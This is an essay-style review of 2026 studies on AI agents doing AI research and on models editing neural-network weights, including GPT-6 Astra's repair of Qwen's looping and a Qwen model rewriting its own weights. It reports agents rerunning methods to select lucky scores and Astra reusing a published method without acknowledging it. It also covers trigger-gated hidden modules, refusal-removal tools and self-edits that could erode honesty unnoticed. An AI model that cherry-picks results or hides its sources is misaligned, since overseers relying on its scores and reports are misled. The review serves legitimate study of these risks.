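The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did the same thing. The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same method, hoping for a luckier score. They reported none of these as a success. But people who can't interpret the weights depend heavily on the scores, and an AI that selects lucky scores makes them less reliable.

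AIs do better when they can apply known methods. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, by itself from only a fairly vague prompt. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. Their starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every successful idea resembled something already published. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two studies in which agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research question, but the researchers who had originally studied each question rejected the results.

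Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't acknowledge this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments with poor results. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result, so having the right idea wasn't enough either.

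## GPT-6 Astra edits another model's weights

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported the most direct test of the old expectation that an AI would rewrite minds made of software. The four researchers, all at MIT, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to read, repair and write the weights of other neural networks without gradient descent, a task they call weight-space programming. They predict that language models that reason about weights will soon take over optimising them.

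Astra had different tools in different experiments. Matthew Honnibal, who wrote a widely used language-processing library, objects to the researchers' summary of them in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026). It says Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights", then moves straight on to a language model whose maths score rose sixfold. In the maths experiment, Astra wrote Python programs and tested its edits on batches of practice problems. Honnibal argues that one technique that could do both would imply a deep ability, but that Astra used two separate techniques.

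The table combines Honnibal's list of the experiments with figures from Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*.

| Task | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | The numbers | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The numbers | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language a small model was trained on | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 right, at 48% to 62% confidence |
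| Repair a car's controller | 172,000 | The numbers and a recording of one failure | From 0 of 256 successes to 1,024 of 1,024 |
| Write networks for three games | 20,000 | A description of the game | Far better than a trained network in one game, level or worse in two |
| Write a network for Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 rounds of trial runs | Beat small trained networks |
| Say which of two models flatters users | 270 million | Python, later also attention patterns | 0 of 4 right, then 3 of 3 |
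| Improve a language model's maths | 270 and 800 million | Python and up to 50 rounds of trial runs | Large gain in one model, almost none in the other |

Maier used the complete logs that the MIT team released to sort the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The evidence for the car, the written networks and the large maths gain is based on hundreds or thousands of trials each, while the evidence for the naming tasks is based on a handful of correct answers to toy problems that the researchers designed.

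### Reading a network from its numbers

In the first experiment, four networks had learned simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid. Astra received each network's weights as text and had to name the game in a single reply, without running code. It was 99% confident about Breakout.

The inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each label had one input per square of the grid. In Breakout the player's paddle stays on the bottom row, so the "agent" inputs for every other row are always zero, and gradient descent can't change the weights attached to them. Training therefore changes the "agent" weights only along the bottom row, which suggests a paddle. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn the weights into pictures and thought a person could then recognise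 at least three of the games.

Other models can do this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a model small enough to run on a laptop, which named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in roughly an hour each. Downes (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* that Lex Toumbourou worked through examples of weight-space programming with Claude Fable 5.2, which did much better than Claude Opus 5.5.

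Astra's ability to turn long lists of numbers into pictures may explain some of these results. In *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026), Astra recognised the jack of spades from a file of raw colour values that didn't give the picture's width. This ability would help with a network whose inputs form a grid, but much less with a language model, whose weights aren't laid out like a picture of anything.

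The car is the best evidence that Astra can do more than recognise pictures. It had to reverse before jumping a ramp, but its controller, a trained network, never made it do so. Astra read the network's weights and changed 3.5% of them in one reply, without running anything, and the car then succeeded every time. However, this was a single edit to a network thousands of times smaller than even a small language model.

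### Writing a network from scratch

Astra wrote every weight for the three games in one reply. Its Breakout network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network the researchers had trained for 500 million steps. Its Asterix network scored 53 against the trained network's 55, and its Seaquest network scored 53 against 89.

Astra did this by thinking of a rule, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then choosing weights that carry out the rule. In Go, its network tracked features such as how many empty points surround each group of stones. Maier accepts that turning a program into working weights is a real ability, but points out that it doesn't show that Astra understands weights produced by training. These networks are more like Deep Blue or the corridor fan, in which somebody chose each number for a purpose. Maier also notes that the researchers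 never tested the same rules written as ordinary code.

Trial runs made a large difference in Go. Against a trained network of the same size, the network Astra wrote won 26% to 43% of games when Astra couldn't test it, and 70% to 79% when Astra could use 50 rounds of trial runs.

### Repairing the loops in Qwen

In the best-known experiment, researchers asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million parameters, better at maths. In its "thinking" mode, Qwen reasons in writing before it answers, and it often starts repeating the same few lines and never stops. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers' prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it, according to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

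Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what Astra did from the logs:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was a useful piece of reasoning, and the other was a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles.
2. It ran all eight through Qwen and averaged the activations at one layer separately for the two kinds of text. The difference between the averages gave a "loop direction", much as researchers find persona vectors.
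3. It examined the last matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19. Each column of this matrix is a list of 1,024 numbers that one neuron adds to the model's running total when it is active. Astra measured how far each column pointed along the loop direction.
4. It subtracted some multiple of that part from the columns and tested the result on practice problems.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the loop direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a column is (2, 1). The column's part along the loop direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting this part once gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along the loop direction, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Subtracting it six times gives (−5.2, −8.6), whose part along the loop direction is −10. The neuron now pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it. The column's part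 at right angles to the loop direction stays the same.

Subtracting once from every column in the two layers raised accuracy on the practice problems from about 9% to 33%, and subtracting three times raised it to 48%. A random direction gave only 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered. Astra's final edit subtracted six times, but only from the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping, and reached 55%. It changed 131,072 weights (two layers of 64 columns, with 1,024 numbers in each column), or 0.016% of the model. The edit reverses a signal, although the researchers describe it as removing a problem. It is also a rank-one change, like a ROME edit.

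The edited model also did far better on new problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| | Unedited Qwen | After Astra's edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Barry and others who tested the published edit got similar scores, so the improvement is real. It took a lot of work to find. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that Astra used 80 Python runs and 50 evaluation requests, each of which could include hundreds of problems, over 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage. The last 17 requests only retested the finished edit. Barry calculates that finding the loop direction took 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours.

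### A switch that does nearly the same thing

A day after the results appeared, a user posted a challenge on the page that hosts the released logs. The user repeated the MIT test and got 7.2%, close to the published score, then ran the unedited model with thinking off, which is Qwen's default. It scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted, and only 6 of 2,000 answers reached the length limit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes this test and one by Jonathan Coletti, who found that with thinking off, the edit lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score by 2.2 points.

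Takehi and colleagues answered that they had chosen a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that switching thinking off "does not fix the weights". This reasonably defends the experiment as a test of repair, because thinking mode was broken before the edit and worked afterwards. But it does little to justify using the sixfold figure as a measure of mathematical ability, since in Coletti's tests the repaired thinking mode scored 50.2% and the unedited model with thinking off scored 45.8%. The researchers themselves say in their post that the edit lets Qwen finish answers it could already work out.

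The paper's comparison with a second model supports this. Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, rarely loops, so Astra had no such obstacle to remove. Its edits raised Gemma's maths score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, and Astra reported the gain as "not established".

The method is also unreliable. When the researchers allowed Astra only 10 or 25 evaluation requests, most answers still looped and Qwen scored 12.3% and 14.1%. They made only one attempt at each budget, so nobody could tell how much luck was involved. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports three more attempts by Astra at the Qwen repair, which raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three edits were in layer 23, although the original was in layers 15 and 19, and the most successful one changed just 1,023 weights. As with facts, a successful edit doesn't show that the fault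 was where the edit was made.

The experiments covered seven kinds of test and two sizes of Qwen. In 6 of the 16 attempts, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. The larger model, with 9 billion parameters, already scored 97.7% on MATH-500. On other tests, the edits Astra kept for this model added 1.5 to 3 points.

### Other ways to stop the loops

Goedecke argues that Astra did "exactly what a competent human researcher could have and would have done". Wang and colleagues agree that the edit is a form of steering, stored in the weights instead of applied while the model runs. But they found that Astra's short made-up texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real loops did, so Astra made at least one good choice that another researcher might have missed.

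Once someone has the direction, the rest of the search is routine. Barry treated it as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The aim was to push tokens inside loops away from the direction, with little effect on productive tokens, while changing as few weights as possible. The solver took a few minutes, and its edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500. Astra's edit scored 50.9% in the same test and changed eight times as many weights. When Barry found a direction automatically, without any of Astra's texts, the resulting edit scored 47.8%.

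The MIT team had not compared Astra's edit with ordinary training, the most obvious comparison. Syed (2026) did so in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuning Qwen on its own correct answers but allowing only the weights with the largest gradients to change. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0%, while Astra's edit reached about 19%. Each training run took less than ten minutes. When Syed restored the longer limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, compared with about 46% for the fine-tuned models, which tended to stop too early. Adding a fine-tuned edit at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%.

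Belrose and Pope would have predicted the first of these results, because gradient descent found a repair without anyone looking for a loop direction. The combined result fits their view less well, because an edit that came from examining the model improved on training alone, at least in this experiment.

Syed also tested whether the small number of changed weights means that an edit is precise. Fine-tuning 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped, but fine-tuning 139,750, about as many as Astra changed, worked as well as fine-tuning carefully chosen ones. Changing only 0.016% of the model's weights therefore doesn't show that an edit is precise, because that is enough to fix this fault in many different ways.

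### Can an editor add a skill?

Later studies have gone beyond repairs. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four leading AIs 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and asked them to edit a small model's weights so that it could do the task without examples in the prompt. Without examples, the unedited model scored almost zero. In the runs that Claude Fable 5.1 finished, its edits raised the score to 88.5%, about the same as the unedited model scored with the examples in its prompt.

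These edits were narrow. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13%, while putting examples in the prompt still gave 89%. The editors had written a detector for the exact format they were told about. When they knew they would be scored on four wordings, the average across the four rose from 32% to 78%, so they could write broader edits once they were told how broad the skill should be. Some edits also affected other tasks. Those by Google's Gemini 4 lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points, and two of them changed fewer than 5,000 weights.

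The model could already do all six tasks when it saw examples, so the edits mostly made an existing skill easier to call up. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tested AIs on a wider range of 152 tasks on small models, scored so that 0 means no improvement and 100 means a perfect result. The best AI, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 51.0. Teaching the small models skills was the hardest kind of task for most AIs, but two closed more than 90% of the gap to a perfect score in answer set programming, a way of writing logic problems that is rare in training data.

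Researchers disagree about how much an AI can add to a model by editing its weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini and colleagues, 2026) treats adding complex knowledge that a model never learned as infeasible, and tests whether an AI will decline to try. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes new abilities into a small model. The agent adds neurons and attention heads that output exactly zero until a trigger appears, so the model's behaviour on unrelated text doesn't change.

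This resembles what Astra did for Breakout and Go. If an editor can state a skill as a procedure, it can build a part that carries out that procedure. Nobody can state a procedure for good mathematical judgment, so training is still the only method known to work for skills like that. Goedecke compares direct editing to changing a compiled program one machine instruction at a time, when rewriting the source code would be easier.

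### Values are harder to find

Only one of the eight MIT experiments concerned something like a value. Astra had to say which of two versions of Gemma was sycophantic. With only the weights and Python, it was wrong in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it had chosen, it was right in all three attempts, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Astra didn't try to make the sycophantic model more honest.

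WeightBench includes tasks in which an AI must remove sycophancy from a model without damaging it much. Skianis and Likas summarise its results by saying that agents cannot yet patch language models.

Refusals are one kind of value that is easier to change because, like loops, they are easy to recognise in a transcript. People can already delete them from open models with Heretic, a free tool that finds a direction linked to refusing and removes it. Goedecke points out that Astra's method is nearly the same. But to make a model refuse the right requests and no others, an editor would first need to know which requests those are.

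### A model that edits itself

Astra edited models much less capable than itself. Seventeen days later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He et al., 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-27B had improved its own weights. The model was given a record of its mistakes on maths problems. It could write Python to inspect and change its weights, and could run itself up to 20 times, but it couldn't use gradients.

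The researchers report eight sessions in which they tested each edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to keep it. This makes it harder for a model to benefit from lucky scores, as AIs did when they tried to invent training methods. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because fewer answers ran out of tokens. That edit added 0.5 to one type of parameter throughout the network, a much blunter change than Astra's.

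Fan and colleagues also made a copy of the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix with very large random numbers, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to 0%. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix, in which the largest weight was now 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. It also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. These changes raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. If the model had changed only the damaged matrix, accuracy would have reached 55.0%.

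The model has taken a small step into the third of Yudkowsky's four stages, where a program connects a measure of its own thinking to the part responsible. In an earlier session it compared activations on answers that finished and answers that didn't, weakened the difference slightly in layer 8, and gained about one point. Yudkowsky's recursive self-improvement would need each edit to make the next one easier. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, because every session started from the original weights.

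Among the smaller versions of Qwen, the 2-billion-parameter model did not edit its own weights. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to theirs, and their tests showed that this did harm. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its changes, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit anyway, and its accuracy on new maths problems fell from 47.5% to zero. The researchers could see the failure at once and still had the original weights. The same check would have missed a self-edit that made the model slightly less honest without changing its maths score.
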